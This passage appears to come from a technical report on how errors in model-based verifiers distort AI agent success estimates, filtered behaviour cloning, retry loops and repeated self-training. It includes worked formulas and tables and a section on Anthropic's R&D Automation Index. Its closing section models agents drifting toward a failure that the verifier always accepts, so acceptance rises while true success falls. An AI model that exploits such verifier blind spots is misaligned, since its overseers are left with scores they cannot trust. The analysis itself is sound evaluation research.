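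Suppose the developer measured the verifier on the weaker agent, with a TPR of 0.84 and a TNR of 0.63, and then built the stronger agent. The verifier accepts 70.4% of the new agent's attempts. The corrected score is

(0.704 + 0.63 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.63 − 1) = 0.71.

The true success rate is 47%, so the correction has moved the score slightly further from the truth. With the weaker agent's error rates, false positives and false negatives balance at a success rate of about 70%, so the formula barely changes a score near 70%. If the error rates came from 200 labelled attempts by the weaker agent, the 95% interval would run from about 55% to 87%, which excludes the true value.

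The correction distorts the comparison between the two agents even more. The weaker agent's corrected score is 33%, which is right, so the stronger agent appears to lead by 38 points. Its true lead is 14 points. The lead in the raw scores was 18 points, so the correction increases the overstatement from 4 points to 24.

Fiedler found similar failures when two models shared one set of error rates. In the biology test with the Mistral judge, the shared correction widened Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 points to 33, although Gemma was really 4.8 points ahead. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

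Fiedler recommends that developers report J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a good reason not to use one model's error rates to correct the other's score. A small difference is only weak evidence that the rates can be shared, because the TPR and the false positive rate can rise together and leave J almost unchanged. Andrade and colleagues' verifier had similar J values on GPT-4o's attempts (0.43) and the strongest agent's (0.37), yet correcting the strongest agent's score with GPT-4o's error rates gives 78%. Developers should therefore compare the TPR and the false positive rate separately.

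Even then, modest differences can matter when two agents are close. On the mathematics questions in Fiedler's study, the two models differed by only 0.3 points, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, and the intervals for that gap excluded zero.

Each agent therefore needs its own labelled sample whenever the developer wants to publish its true success rate or claim that it is better than another agent. A new version of the same agent also needs its own sample, since training can change which mistakes the agent makes. Reusing the verifier's error rates is reasonable if the agent and the verifier stay the same and only the proportion of easy and hard tasks changes, provided difficulty doesn't affect those rates. During development, raw scores may be enough to detect large improvements, but the developer should read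 some of the newly accepted attempts to check that they are real successes.

With 200 labels per agent, PPI++ gives a margin of error of about 8 to 9 points for the difference between two agents when their samples are independent. Claims about smaller differences need more labels. Running both agents on the same tasks and labelling the same subset can reduce this margin, because hard tasks then tend to lower both scores.

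### A published figure based on model ratings

The same questions arise when a model rates something other than task success. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an R&D Automation Index that estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to track AI development inside such labs.

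The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without a human. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI does large parts of a task under close human direction at level 3. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Anthropic put more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above and 26% at level 4, up from less than 1% at level 4 in February.

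According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, researchers sampled 20% of activities each week in July, and an agent built on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks, so Claude was helping to measure its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

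Anthropic compared the tasks with those from January 2026 and found no increase in entirely new work done by people. This helps check whether staff had moved on to tasks that the index missed, but not whether the ratings were accurate. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data so that they can monitor measurements such as this one.

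The formula for p implies that mistaking level 3 for level 4 could have a large effect, because about two thirds of the work was rated level 3. If the rater made this mistake on one in ten level 3 tasks and made no other errors, about 7 of the 26 points would be false positives. A constant rate of such errors can't explain the rise since February, though. February's score was below 1%, so the rater can't have wrongly put more than about 1% of all tasks at level 4 that month. The rise could be exaggerated only if these errors became more common, for instance because more of the work came close to the boundary between the two levels.

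In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a broader study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside readers can't judge between them without seeing it.

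## Choosing demonstrations for behaviour cloning

Filtered behaviour cloning trains an agent only on attempts that the verifier accepted, so it also trains the agent to copy false positives. If the deodorant attempt gets into the training set, the agent learns to take the first search result without comparing prices.

### The procedure and the training objective

1. A person or a model proposes tasks.
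2. An agent attempts each task one or more times. It can be the agent the developer wants to improve or a stronger one.
3. The verifier judges every attempt.
4. The developer keeps the accepted attempts and discards the rest.
5. The developer trains the agent to reproduce the actions in the kept attempts.

Training changes the policy's parameters θ to make the kept actions as likely as possible. It maximises

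L(θ) = Σᵢ V(qᵢ, τᵢ) × Σₜ log π_θ(aᵢₜ | qᵢ, hᵢₜ).

Here qᵢ is the task, τᵢ the attempt and aᵢₜ the action at step t. The history hᵢₜ is everything the agent had seen and done before that action, and π_θ is the probability the policy assigns to the action. The verdict V is 1 for accepted attempts and 0 for rejected ones, so rejected attempts add nothing to the sum.

In behaviour cloning, a verifier's false negative only removes a good example from the training data, while a false positive makes the agent more likely to take wrong actions. Each step counts equally in training, so an attempt with 20 steps has four times as much influence as one with five.

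### What precision means for the trained agent

Accepted successes make up a share TPR × s of all attempts, so the precision of the kept set is

precision = TPR × s / p.

For an agent that succeeds on 47% of its tasks, precision is 60% with the lenient verifier and 72% with the stricter one. An agent that copied the accepted attempts perfectly would succeed at those rates, 13 and 25 points above the original 47%. A verifier that accepts attempts at random has a precision of s, the agent's original success rate, so copying the attempts it accepts would not improve the agent.

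Human demonstrations can fail too. Pan and colleagues checked a sample of human demonstrations from a large Android collection and found that about 36% had failed, often because the person stopped early or did the wrong task. The sample's precision was therefore about 64%, between the two verifiers' figures.

The precision applies to the mix of tasks in the kept set, which is easier than the original mix. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 84%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 10%. The average success rate is still 47%, and the lenient verifier's kept set still has a precision of 60%. But precision is 90% on the easy tasks and only 16% on the hard ones, so a perfect copy would succeed on 53% of tasks drawn from the original mix.

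A trained agent can also do better than the verifier's precision suggests. It usually takes the action its policy rates most probable, so correct actions in the demonstrations may outweigh scattered mistakes. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. Verifiers tend to accept failures that look plausible, such as buying the first search result, and an agent that sees the same shortcut in many demonstrations may take it every time.

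### Purity against yield

The formula for precision can also be written in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × s / (1 − s).

The purity of the kept set therefore depends on the ratio of TPR to FPR, and a small change in a low FPR can matter more than a large change in TPR. The next table compares two verifiers on 1,000 attempts by an agent that succeeds on 22% of its tasks. One has a TPR of 0.97 and an FPR of 0.37, close to what Andrade and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Flash on desktop tasks. The other has a TPR of 0.68 and an FPR of 0.01, the rates of the Universal Verifier on its internal test set.

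| | TPR 0.97, FPR 0.37 | TPR 0.68, FPR 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes kept | 213 | 150 |
| Failures kept | 289 | 8 |
| Total kept (rounded) | 502 | 157 |
| Precision | 43% | 95% |

The permissive verifier keeps 63 more successes, but also 281 more failures. A developer using the strict verifier can make up the difference by sampling about 1,430 attempts instead of 1,000, which would yield 214 successes and 11 failures. At 15 cents an attempt, the cost in one large web pipeline, the extra 430 attempts would cost about $65. The full cost would be higher if the strict verifier needed more model calls to judge each attempt.

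The 95% precision depends heavily on the false positive rate staying at 1%. With the rates Rosset and colleagues measured on the outside test set (8% false positives and 69% true positives), precision would be 71%.

Weak agents make the problem worse. If the agent succeeds on only 5% of its tasks, the permissive verifier keeps about 400 of the 1,000 attempts, and 88% of those it keeps are failures. The strict verifier, with an FPR of 1%, keeps about 44, of which 34 are successes. A developer can raise the success rate s by having a stronger agent make the attempts or by starting with easier tasks.

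### What false negatives remove

A verifier is more likely to reject some kinds of success than others, which leaves those kinds underrepresented in the demonstrations. The developer could make up for random rejections by sampling more attempts, but that doesn't correct this imbalance.

A verifier that judges demonstrations against the usual solution may reject those that solve the task another way. If it rejects every OpenTable booking by an agent that was asked to use Resy, the trained agent never sees that alternative and may give up when Resy has no table. Self-grounded verification carries some of this risk because it starts from the usual way to do a task.

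The verifier may reject more good attempts at hard tasks because, as VeriCUA's results showed, more requirements give it more chances to withhold approval. Even more good attempts can be lost when a pipeline checks each one repeatedly. *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had a model check each exploratory run after every four actions, up to 40, and stopped the run at the first negative verdict. If each check independently passed 90% of good partial runs, only 59% of good runs would pass the five checks needed to reach 20 actions, and 35% would pass all ten.

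Retrying hard tasks until the verifier accepts an attempt doesn't solve this. In the example with easy and hard tasks, an attempt at a hard task that the lenient verifier accepts has only a 16% chance of being a real success, however many rejected attempts came before it. The developer would fill the gap mostly with failures. Hard tasks need a stricter check, such as a handwritten script or human review, which is practical if the developer uses it only for those tasks.

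### When a failed attempt still teaches something

A failed attempt can contain many good steps. Pahuja, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explorer* that the attempts their verifier rejected could still teach an agent to fill in forms and to find and use elements on a page. They did not test this by training on those attempts.

The steps in a failed attempt are most useful when the mistake comes late or something outside the agent's control causes the failure. An agent that finds the right product but then meets a login wall has still demonstrated the search well. Steps that carry out a wrong plan are less useful, even if each click lands where the agent intended. In the deodorant attempt, the search was reasonable, but the agent made a mistake when it added the first result without comparing prices.

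A developer can keep the good steps by replacing the single verdict V with a separate weight for each step. In Pan and colleagues' version, the evaluator classifies each step as completing the task, making progress, or contributing nothing, and training uses only the first two classes. Rosset and colleagues' verifier reports where each error occurred, so a developer could also cut the attempt just before the first serious error. The shortened attempt would teach the agent how to begin the task but not when to stop.

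Another option is to change the task to fit the attempt. The deodorant attempt is a correct demonstration of "search for 'deodorant killer' and put the first result in the cart". *NNetNav* and *Explorer* do this on a large scale. An agent explores a website, and a model then writes an instruction that describes what the agent did. This should raise the share of real successes, because the instruction doesn't require anything the website can't do. The verifier is still necessary, because exploration can be aimless and the instruction can describe more than the agent achieved.

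### A small test with a comparison group

The iPhone experiment by Pan and colleagues is useful because it includes an agent trained without a filter. They started with CogAgent, a vision-language model trained mostly on web and Android demonstrations. It made 737 attempts at 80 training tasks in the phone's built-in apps. A captioning model and Mixtral then rated each step. The researchers compared three agents on 52 other tasks:

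| Agent | iPhone tasks solved (of 52) | Android tasks solved (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 15 |
| Trained on all of its own steps | 11 | 18.9 |
| Trained on the approved steps only | 14 | 26.0 |

The iPhone agent trained on filtered demonstrations solved 14 of 52 tasks, 75% more than the original agent. Training without filtering produced half of that gain, bringing the total to 11, so only the other three tasks can be credited to the evaluator. A difference that small could easily be chance.

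The Android experiment provides stronger evidence. It used a different agent, Auto-UI, and 560 training tasks, and the researchers repeated the training three times. The filtered agent solved about seven more tasks than the unfiltered one, and results varied by only about one task between runs. That variation does not include the uncertainty from testing on only 96 tasks.

In both experiments the unfiltered agent had more training data but did worse than the filtered one, so the benefit of removing bad steps outweighed the loss of data. The unfiltered agents also improved, although copying their own attempts perfectly would have left their success rate unchanged. This may be because training strengthened the actions they already chose most often, which would make their occasional mistakes rarer.

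People agreed with the evaluator on 43 of 50 steps sampled from the iPhone attempts, or 86%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 93%. This rate counts both wrongly approved and wrongly rejected steps as errors, so it doesn't show what share of the steps in the training set were correct.

### Large pipelines that filter with a model

Later projects applied the same procedure to thousands of websites.

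In *Explorer*, GPT-4o proposes a task from a site's homepage, makes it more specific while carrying it out, and then writes a final description of the task. The verifier, also GPT-4o, reads the actions, the screenshots and a text version of the last page. It accepted 94,000 of 175,000 attempts, at 28 cents per accepted attempt. Pahuja and colleagues trained small models on about 30,000 of the accepted attempts, after removing those with more than two scrolling actions so that the agents wouldn't learn to scroll too much.

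*NNetNav* used Llama 3.1 70B for every part of the pipeline, including the verifier, and produced more than 10,000 demonstrations from 20 websites. Murty and colleagues then trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on these demonstrations.

| Pipeline and trained model | Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer, Phi-3.5V | Mind2Web-Live (83 live web tasks) | 2.4% | 18.1% |
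| Explorer, Qwen2-VL-7B | Mind2Web-Live (83 live web tasks) | 14.5% | 19.3% |
| NNetNav, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on WebArena sites | WebArena | 1.0% | 16.3% |
| NNetNav, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on live sites | WebVoyager | 4.4% | 35.2% |

The gains are large for models that could barely do the tasks before. The gain for Qwen2-VL-7B is much less certain, because it amounts to four more tasks out of 83 (16 instead of 12). The version of NNetNav trained only on live sites reached 9.5% on WebArena, so part of NNetNav's gain there probably comes from practice on the same sites. The WebVoyager scores come from a GPT-4V judge, which may have counted some failures as successes, while WebArena and Mind2Web-Live check for conditions that people wrote in advance.

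Neither paper's main text gives its verifier's error rates, and they can't be inferred from the number of accepted attempts. Explorer's verifier accepted 54% of attempts. If it had the rates implied for GPT-4o in *AgentRewardBench* (TPR 0.83, FPR 0.13), about 90% of the accepted attempts would be real successes. That share would be 70% with the stricter profile and only 3% with the lenient one, though 3% is implausible for attempts whose descriptions a model wrote afterwards. *AgentRewardBench* also tested NNetNav's verifier on attempts by other agents and found its precision to be below 70%.

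*Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) reports its judge's accuracy. Its pipeline, InSTA, uses Llama 3.1 70B to propose tasks for 150,000 websites, attempt them and estimate the probability that each attempt succeeded. On tasks from 100 sites, the judge agreed with human labels 81.7% of the time. When it was completely certain, its accuracy was 93.1%, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.82. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 4% on the certain cases. However, if there was one attempt per site, the precision is based on only about 20 accepted attempts.

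InSTA keeps an attempt only if the judge rates it as certain that the attempt succeeded and that the agent was on the right track. The attempt must also contain at least three actions and no server error, CAPTCHA or block. About 25,000 attempts were rated as certain successes, and the other rules reduced these to 7,463 demonstrations. The minimum length is sensible because verifiers accept many short failures, but it also removes tasks that need only one or two actions.

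InSTA's data helped most when human data was scarce. Trabucco and colleagues measured how often the trained agent chose the right element and action at each step of human demonstrations from Mind2Web. Adding InSTA's data raised this accuracy by a relative 89.5% when the training set had 32 human actions, and by 12.1% when it had 256. An agent trained on all the human data plus InSTA's did about as well on the standard tests as one trained on the human data alone. It did far better on 500 demonstrations from InSTA, but those had passed the same judge as InSTA's training data.

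The FaraGen pipeline in *Fara-7B* (2025) also proposes, executes and verifies tasks automatically, for less than $1 per trajectory. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a rebuilt version. Its reasons for the change include the limited reliability of verification from a single perspective and the limits of the open web, where the agent never sees a successful login, a confirmed purchase or a sent message. A better verifier can't supply demonstrations of these tasks, because the pipeline doesn't produce any. The new version therefore adds artificial environments, such as a working calendar, where an agent can finish the tasks safely.

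### How much the filter's quality matters

These experiments each varied something different. Pan and colleagues compared training with and without a filter, but the filter also reduced the amount of data. Pahuja and colleagues kept the same filter and varied the amount of data. Performance improved rapidly with the first quarter of the data and more gradually with the rest. Murty and colleagues kept the filter and the number of demonstrations the same and changed how they collected the demonstrations. Exploring first and writing the task afterwards gave 7.2% on WebArena, compared with 4.2% when a model wrote the tasks first.

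None of these comparisons varies the verifier's accuracy while holding the number of demonstrations fixed. The precision formula gives good reason to expect that a set with a higher share of successful demonstrations will train a better agent, and Pan and colleagues' results also suggest this, but the size of the effect has to be inferred.

A researcher could test this directly by taking the 1,000 attempts in the earlier table and drawing 150 at random from each verifier's kept set, matching the tasks as closely as possible. One training set would contain about 64 real successes and the other about 143. The researcher would train identical agents on the two sets and score them with scripts or human judges. A third agent, trained on 150 successes confirmed by people, would show how much a perfect filter could add.

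### Setting the threshold and auditing the kept set

A developer can begin by choosing the precision the training set should have. Rearranging the odds formula gives the ratio of TPR to FPR that the verifier needs:

TPR / FPR = [precision / (1 − precision)] × (1 − s) / s.

For a precision of 90%, the requirements are:

| Agent's success rate | Ratio of TPR to FPR needed | Highest FPR allowed if TPR is 0.80 |
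|---|---|---|
| 47% | 10 | 7.9% |
| 22% | 32 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 171 | 0.5% |

The threshold should therefore be stricter for weak agents and hard tasks. If the verifier gives scores, the developer can label some attempts and choose the lowest cut-off that meets the requirement. This works only if the scores separate successes from failures. The confidence scores that Andrade and colleagues collected were bunched together and did this poorly. Rescaling their eight-verdict vote shares instead would raise precision from about 58% to 68% when s is 0.47.

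When no cut-off is strict enough, it is better to treat an abstention as a rejection or a request for human review than as a weak approval. One reason Sun and colleagues designed VeriCUA to abstain was to keep it from assigning training labels without evidence. On OSWorld, 114 of the 142 attempts it accepted were successes, a precision of 80%. Adding all 79 attempts on which it abstained to the training set would lower this to 71%. If people reviewed those 79 and kept only the 42 successes, the set would grow to 184 attempts and its precision would rise to 85%.

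Before training, the developer should have people label a random sample of the kept attempts. This measures precision without separate estimates of TPR, FPR and s. About 310 labels are enough to estimate a precision of 72% to within 5 points, or about 73 if the precision is 95%. Longer attempts have more influence on training, so it also helps to calculate the share of kept steps that come from failed attempts.

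A developer can review a sample of the rejected attempts to see which successes the filter discards. In the example with 1,000 attempts, the strict verifier rejects about 843, of which 70 are real successes, so a sample of 100 rejections would contain about eight successes. If most of these involve long tasks or unusual routes, the developer should change the criteria or send similar attempts to human reviewers. Lowering the threshold would also recover some of them, but it would let in failures of every kind.

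The audit should count the accepted failures and record how each one went wrong. Ten unrelated mistakes in a sample of 200 are less worrying than ten attempts in which the agent bought the first search result. At that rate, a set of 30,000 demonstrations would contain about 1,500 examples of the same shortcut, and the developer should search the whole set for it before training.

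## Self-improvement by retrying with the verifier's feedback

Filtered behaviour cloning discards rejected attempts. Instead, an agent can retry the task after reading the verifier's verdict and its own notes on the rejected attempt. Shinn, Cassano and colleagues introduced a widely used version of this procedure, Reflexion, in 2023. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the agent learns only through the text it reads before the next attempt.

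Reflexion relied on an outside function to score each attempt. Pan and colleagues replaced that function with a model-based verifier. This makes the method usable on tasks that have no scoring function, but exposes it to the verifier's errors.

### From verdict to new attempt

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. The verifier judges the attempt. If it accepts, the process ends.
3. If it rejects, the agent reviews the record of the attempt and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently.
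4. The agent saves the reflection in a memory and starts the task again from the beginning, with the memory in its context.
5. The cycle repeats until the verifier accepts or the agent runs out of retries.

If the verifier rejects the deodorant attempt, the agent might note that it should sort the category by price and then check out. Or it might wrongly conclude that its search phrase was poor, search with a different one, and take the first result again.

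In the VisualWebArena experiment by Andrade and colleagues, the agent saw its screenshots and actions, its earlier reflections and a status such as "FAILURE", but not the verifier's reasons. Pan and colleagues also kept only the verdict and discarded the explanation. Without those reasons, the agent had to diagnose its own mistakes. Andrade and colleagues noticed that it sometimes just agreed with what it had done before. To reduce this, they had it list possible reasons for the outcome before writing the reflection.

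Errors can enter at three points. If the verifier accepts a failure, the retries stop and the agent never corrects it. If the verifier rejects a success, the agent redoes a finished task and may fail this time. The agent can also write a false reflection, even after a correct verdict, and it then reads that reflection before every later attempt.

The procedure also needs an environment that resets. On a live shopping site, an agent that retries a completed purchase will buy the item twice.

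### How many failures the agent repairs

Let r be the chance that a retry works, and R the share of initially failed tasks that the agent eventually repairs. The verifier must first reject the failed attempt, which it does with probability TNR. The retry then either works or leaves the agent where it was before:

R = TNR × [r + (1 − r) × R].

Solving for R gives

R = TNR × r / (1 − TNR × (1 − r)).

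This assumes that the verifier accepts every repaired task and that the agent stops at the first acceptance. With a limit of K retries, R is multiplied by 1 − [TNR × (1 − r)]ᴷ. The table shows the share of failures repaired when each retry has a 20% chance of working.

| Retries allowed | Lenient verifier | Stricter verifier | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 49% |
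| 10 | 15% | 33% | 89% |
| No limit | 15% | 33% | 100% |

After three retries with the lenient verifier, further retries add almost no successes, because the verifier has already accepted most of the remaining failures. With a perfect verifier, the agent keeps retrying until it succeeds.

The formula also assumes that each verdict is independent of the last, which is doubtful because an agent often repeats its mistake and a verifier will probably give similar attempts similar verdicts. Repeated verdicts don't always reduce the number of repairs. If the lenient verifier rejected every failure on 47% of the failed tasks and accepted every failure on the rest, the agent could eventually repair all of that 47% but would never retry the others.

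Repeated mistakes are more damaging when the verifier accepts the failures that would be easiest to repair. Suppose a retry works 40% of the time on half of the failed tasks and never on the other half. The verifier rejects only 20% of failures on the repairable tasks, because they look nearly right, and 74% on the rest. Its overall TNR is still 47% at first and the average chance of a successful retry is still 20%, but the agent eventually repairs only about 5% of its failures. This could happen in practice, because verifiers tend to accept short, plausible failures and reject runs that have obviously gone wrong.

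### When the verifier rejects a success

A false negative can do more harm here than in behaviour cloning, because it makes the agent retry a task it has already completed, and the retry can fail. Pan and colleagues report from a preliminary study that false negatives hurt their agent more than false positives did, because the agent nearly always failed when it had to redo a successful task.

Let c be the chance that the agent succeeds again when it redoes a task it had already solved. The net gain from one round of retries is

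(1 − s) × TNR × r − s × FNR × (1 − c).

The value of c depends partly on the reflection. Suppose the reflection has no effect, so that a retry is just another attempt at the same task. Rerunning every task would then leave the success rate at s, which means that repairs and breakages cancel out: (1 − s) × r = s × (1 − c). Substituting this into the net gain leaves

J × (1 − s) × r.

An agent that learns nothing from its reflections can therefore still score higher by retrying, as long as the verifier's J is above zero, because the verifier then sends back a larger share of failures than of successes.

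The next table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, after one round for an agent that starts at 47% and has a 20% chance of repairing a failure. If the reflection has no effect, c is about 0.77.

| | Lenient verifier | Stricter verifier | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | +5.0 | +7.5 | +10.6 |
| Net change if the reflection has no effect | +3.9 | +5.8 | +10.6 |
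| Net change if every rejected success breaks | +0.3 | 0.0 | +10.6 |

The stricter verifier loses its advantage if the agent fails every time it has to redo a task it had already completed, as Pan and colleagues' agent nearly did. It becomes the better choice once the agent can repeat at least about 10% of the successes that were rejected.

A reflection can make c lower than it would be by chance. Andrade and colleagues instruct the agent to think differently from its previous attempts. This is good advice after a real failure, but when the verifier has wrongly rejected a success, it steers the agent away from a method that worked.

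This danger grows as agents improve. With the stricter verifier, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks would repeat about 98% of its successes if the reflection had no effect. Assuming the agent still repairs 20% of the failures it retries, a round of retries lowers its score if being told that it failed reduces that share to below about 90%.

### What the retry experiments found

In 2024, Pan and colleagues tested retries on WebArena with a GPT-4 agent that succeeded on 14.4% of tasks without them. The agent retried a task only if the verifier judged its attempt a failure, for up to three rounds. With the GPT-4V verifier, the agent's success rate rose by a relative 29%, or about four percentage points. With the cheaper verifier, which combined a captioning model with Mixtral, it rose by a relative 16%, or about two points.

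Andrade and colleagues ran a similar experiment on VisualWebArena with a stronger agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered both the agent and the verifier, and the researchers averaged the results over three runs. They compared three sources of verdicts:

- With reference verdicts from the benchmark's repaired scripts, the agent gained up to 21 points after three rounds.
- With the ordinary verifier, it soon stopped improving and gained very little overall.
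- With self-grounded verification, in which the model first describes how people usually do the task, it improved steadily and gained up to 10.4 points.

The paper describes the last gain as a 24% relative improvement, so the agent must have started at about 43%. To gain 21 points in three retries with perfect verdicts, it would have to repair about 14% of its remaining failures each time. We can combine that value of r with the two verifiers' error rates to predict what they should have achieved. The predictions below account for the successes that the agent loses, and assume that reflections don't affect its chance of repeating a success.

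| Source of verdicts | Predicted gain after three retries | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired scripts | 21 points (used to set r) | Up to 21 points |
| Ordinary verifier (lenient profile) | About 5 points | Minimal |
| Self-grounded verifier (stricter profile) | About 10 points | Up to 10.4 points |

The prediction for the self-grounded verifier is very close, but this may be partly luck, since the model is simple and the reported figures are maximums. The ordinary verifier did worse than predicted, possibly because it accepted the near misses that the agent could most easily have repaired.

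The predictions also depend on the agent stopping once the verifier accepts an attempt, and Andrade and colleagues don't say whether it did. Their reflection prompt has wording for both accepted and rejected attempts, so the agent could reflect on either. But it describes earlier reflections as coming from failed attempts, which suggests that retries normally followed a rejection. If the agent did retry accepted tasks, it would get another chance at those the verifier had wrongly accepted, but it would start with a reflection explaining why its flawed attempt had supposedly worked.

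### Can a model correct itself?

Researchers have long disputed whether a model can correct its own mistakes without outside information. Huang, Chen and colleagues state the sceptical position in the title of *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati examine a related problem in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024). Andrade and colleagues cite both papers in noting that self-improvement and online supervision had so far brought limited benefits and sometimes worsened performance.

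The benefit of retrying depends mainly on whether a model's verdicts on its own work have a J above zero. A model that fails because it misunderstands something may well approve the result for the same reason. For instance, if the agent and the verifier both miscount the objects in a picture, the agent never retries. If the model approved all its mistakes in this way, J would be zero and retrying would not help unless the reflections themselves improved the agent.

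This question can't be answered from the 21-point gain with reference verdicts. The scripts have access to the right answer, and their signal to stop passes some of that information to the agent. Even an agent whose reflections were useless would gain from this, by retrying until it succeeded.

The 10.4-point gain is better evidence for self-correction, because the same model acted and judged. The ordinary verifier also used that model but helped very little, so the model's knowledge was evidently less of a limit than how the researchers had it judge. This weighs against a general claim that models can't usefully check their own work.

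A narrower version of the sceptical view could still be true, in which models are poor at correcting pure reasoning but can improve at web tasks. A web agent receives new information from the environment whenever it acts, and the verifier can compare the agent's claims with the screenshots. A model that rereads its own solution to a logic puzzle has no such record to check against.

It is also unclear how much the reflections contribute, because Andrade and colleagues do not report a comparison in which the agent retried the same rejected tasks without reading its reflections. Such a test would be easy to add. If the agent improved equally with and without reflections, the gain would come from the verifier's choice of which tasks to retry. The test would also show whether reflections harm the agent's performance on tasks that the verifier wrongly rejected.

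### Errors that stay in memory

Reflexion writes a reflection to memory after a rejection, so a false negative makes it explain a failure that never happened. With either the lenient or the stricter verifier, about one in six reflections after the first attempt explain a nonexistent failure if the agent succeeds on 47% of tasks, and about two in three do if it succeeds on 90%.

Some of these reflections do little harm. If a self-grounded verifier rejects a run that found the cheapest item by luck, a note to compare prices next time is good advice. The verifier that required the cheapest item across Ohio and Pennsylvania, when either state would do, could cause more trouble, because an agent that recorded this requirement would face a harder task on every later attempt. Andrade and colleagues also have the agent draw on earlier reflections when it writes new ones, so an invented requirement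 can carry over.

Andrade and colleagues mention several other systems, including *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), that use a verifier to select trajectories and turn them into written memories or tools for use on different tasks. In these systems, the harmful errors are false positives. If the deodorant attempt passed the verifier, the agent might save "search for the product and add the first result to the cart" as a method for finding the cheapest item. It could then make the same mistake when looking for the cheapest blanket or phone case.

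If a failed attempt always produces a faulty memory, the share of faulty memories would be about 1 minus the verifier's precision. For an agent that succeeds on 47% of tasks, that share is 40% with the lenient verifier and 28% with the stricter one. If the agent reads three independent memories at once, the chance that at least one comes from a failed attempt rises to 78% with the lenient verifier and 63% with the stricter one.

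Bad memories can also multiply. When an agent follows a faulty method that the verifier has already accepted, the verifier may accept the new attempt too, and the system then saves a second memory recommending the same method. Trusting methods with many recorded successes would make this worse, because the faulty method's successes would all depend on the same verifier mistake.

Memories that the agent will use on other tasks therefore need a stricter check than a decision to stop retrying one task. For three memories to contain no false positives 90% of the time, the verifier's precision must be about 97%. If the agent succeeds on 47% of tasks and the verifier's true positive rate is 0.80, that precision requires a false positive rate of at most about 2.5%.

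One advantage of written memory over training is that a developer can read and delete it. Finding the right memories to delete is much easier if the system records which attempt produced each memory and which later memories drew on it. When a human reviewer overturns a verdict, the developer can then remove the resulting memory and everything the agent derived from it.

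## Self-improvement by repeated training on the verifier's verdicts

A developer can delete a bad reflection from an agent's memory, but training builds the verifier's mistakes into the agent's weights, where they are much harder to find. If the developer trains repeatedly, each new agent also produces the attempts for the next round, so an error in one round affects every later one.

Developers run this loop in two ways. In repeated filtered cloning, they collect attempts, train on the accepted ones, and repeat the process with the new agent. In reinforcement learning, they use each verdict as a reward and adjust the agent after every small batch of attempts, often for hundreds of steps.

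### Repeated filtered cloning

If an agent copies the accepted attempts perfectly, its new success rate equals the precision of the set it trained on. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of success by TPR / FPR, and after n rounds

sₙ / (1 − sₙ) = (TPR / FPR)ⁿ × s₀ / (1 − s₀).

The lenient verifier multiplies the odds by 1.7 per round and the stricter one by 2.9. An agent that starts at 47% reaches 60%, 72% and 81% after one, two and three rounds with the lenient verifier, and 72%, 88% and 96% with the stricter one. On this calculation, even a poor verifier produces an excellent agent, given enough rounds.

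The calculation treats all tasks as equally hard. If instead half start at a success rate of 84% and half at 10%, three rounds with the lenient verifier raise the average to only 66%, because the hard tasks reach just 35%. The stricter verifier raises it to 86%.

The formula also assumes that the verifier's error rates stay the same from round to round, which is much less plausible because the agent learns to repeat whatever the verifier accepts.

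### A failure that the verifier always accepts

A false positive rate averages over many kinds of failure. The verifier may reject almost every run in which the agent gets lost, but accept every run in which the agent buys the first search result without comparing prices. Training on accepted runs makes the second kind of failure more common among the failures that remain.

Suppose 1% of the agent's attempts end in a failure that the verifier always accepts. Successes pass with probability TPR, so in each round this failure gains on them by a factor of 1 / TPR. After n rounds, the ratio of always-accepted failures to successes is

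(1 / TPR)ⁿ × 0.01 / s₀.

When s₀ is 0.47, these failures outnumber the successes after 37 rounds if the TPR is 0.90, and after 11 rounds if it is 0.70.

The table follows two agents that both start at 47%. One trains with the lenient verifier and the other with a very strict one, which has a TPR of 0.70 and an initial FPR of 0.10. In both cases, the always-accepted failures make up 1% of attempts at the start.

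| Rounds | Lenient: true success rate | Lenient: share accepted | Very strict: true success rate | Very strict: share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 70% | 47% | 38% |
| 1 | 60% | 76% | 86% | 64% |
| 2 | 72% | 80% | 94% | 70% |
| 5 | 90% | 88% | 89% | 73% |
| 10 | 94% | 90% | 57% | 83% |
| 20 | 85% | 91% | 4% | 99% |
| 40 | 41% | 96% | 0% | 100% |

Both agents improve at first because ordinary failures disappear faster than the always-accepted ones spread. Later, the agents get worse, while the verifier continues to accept a growing share of their attempts.

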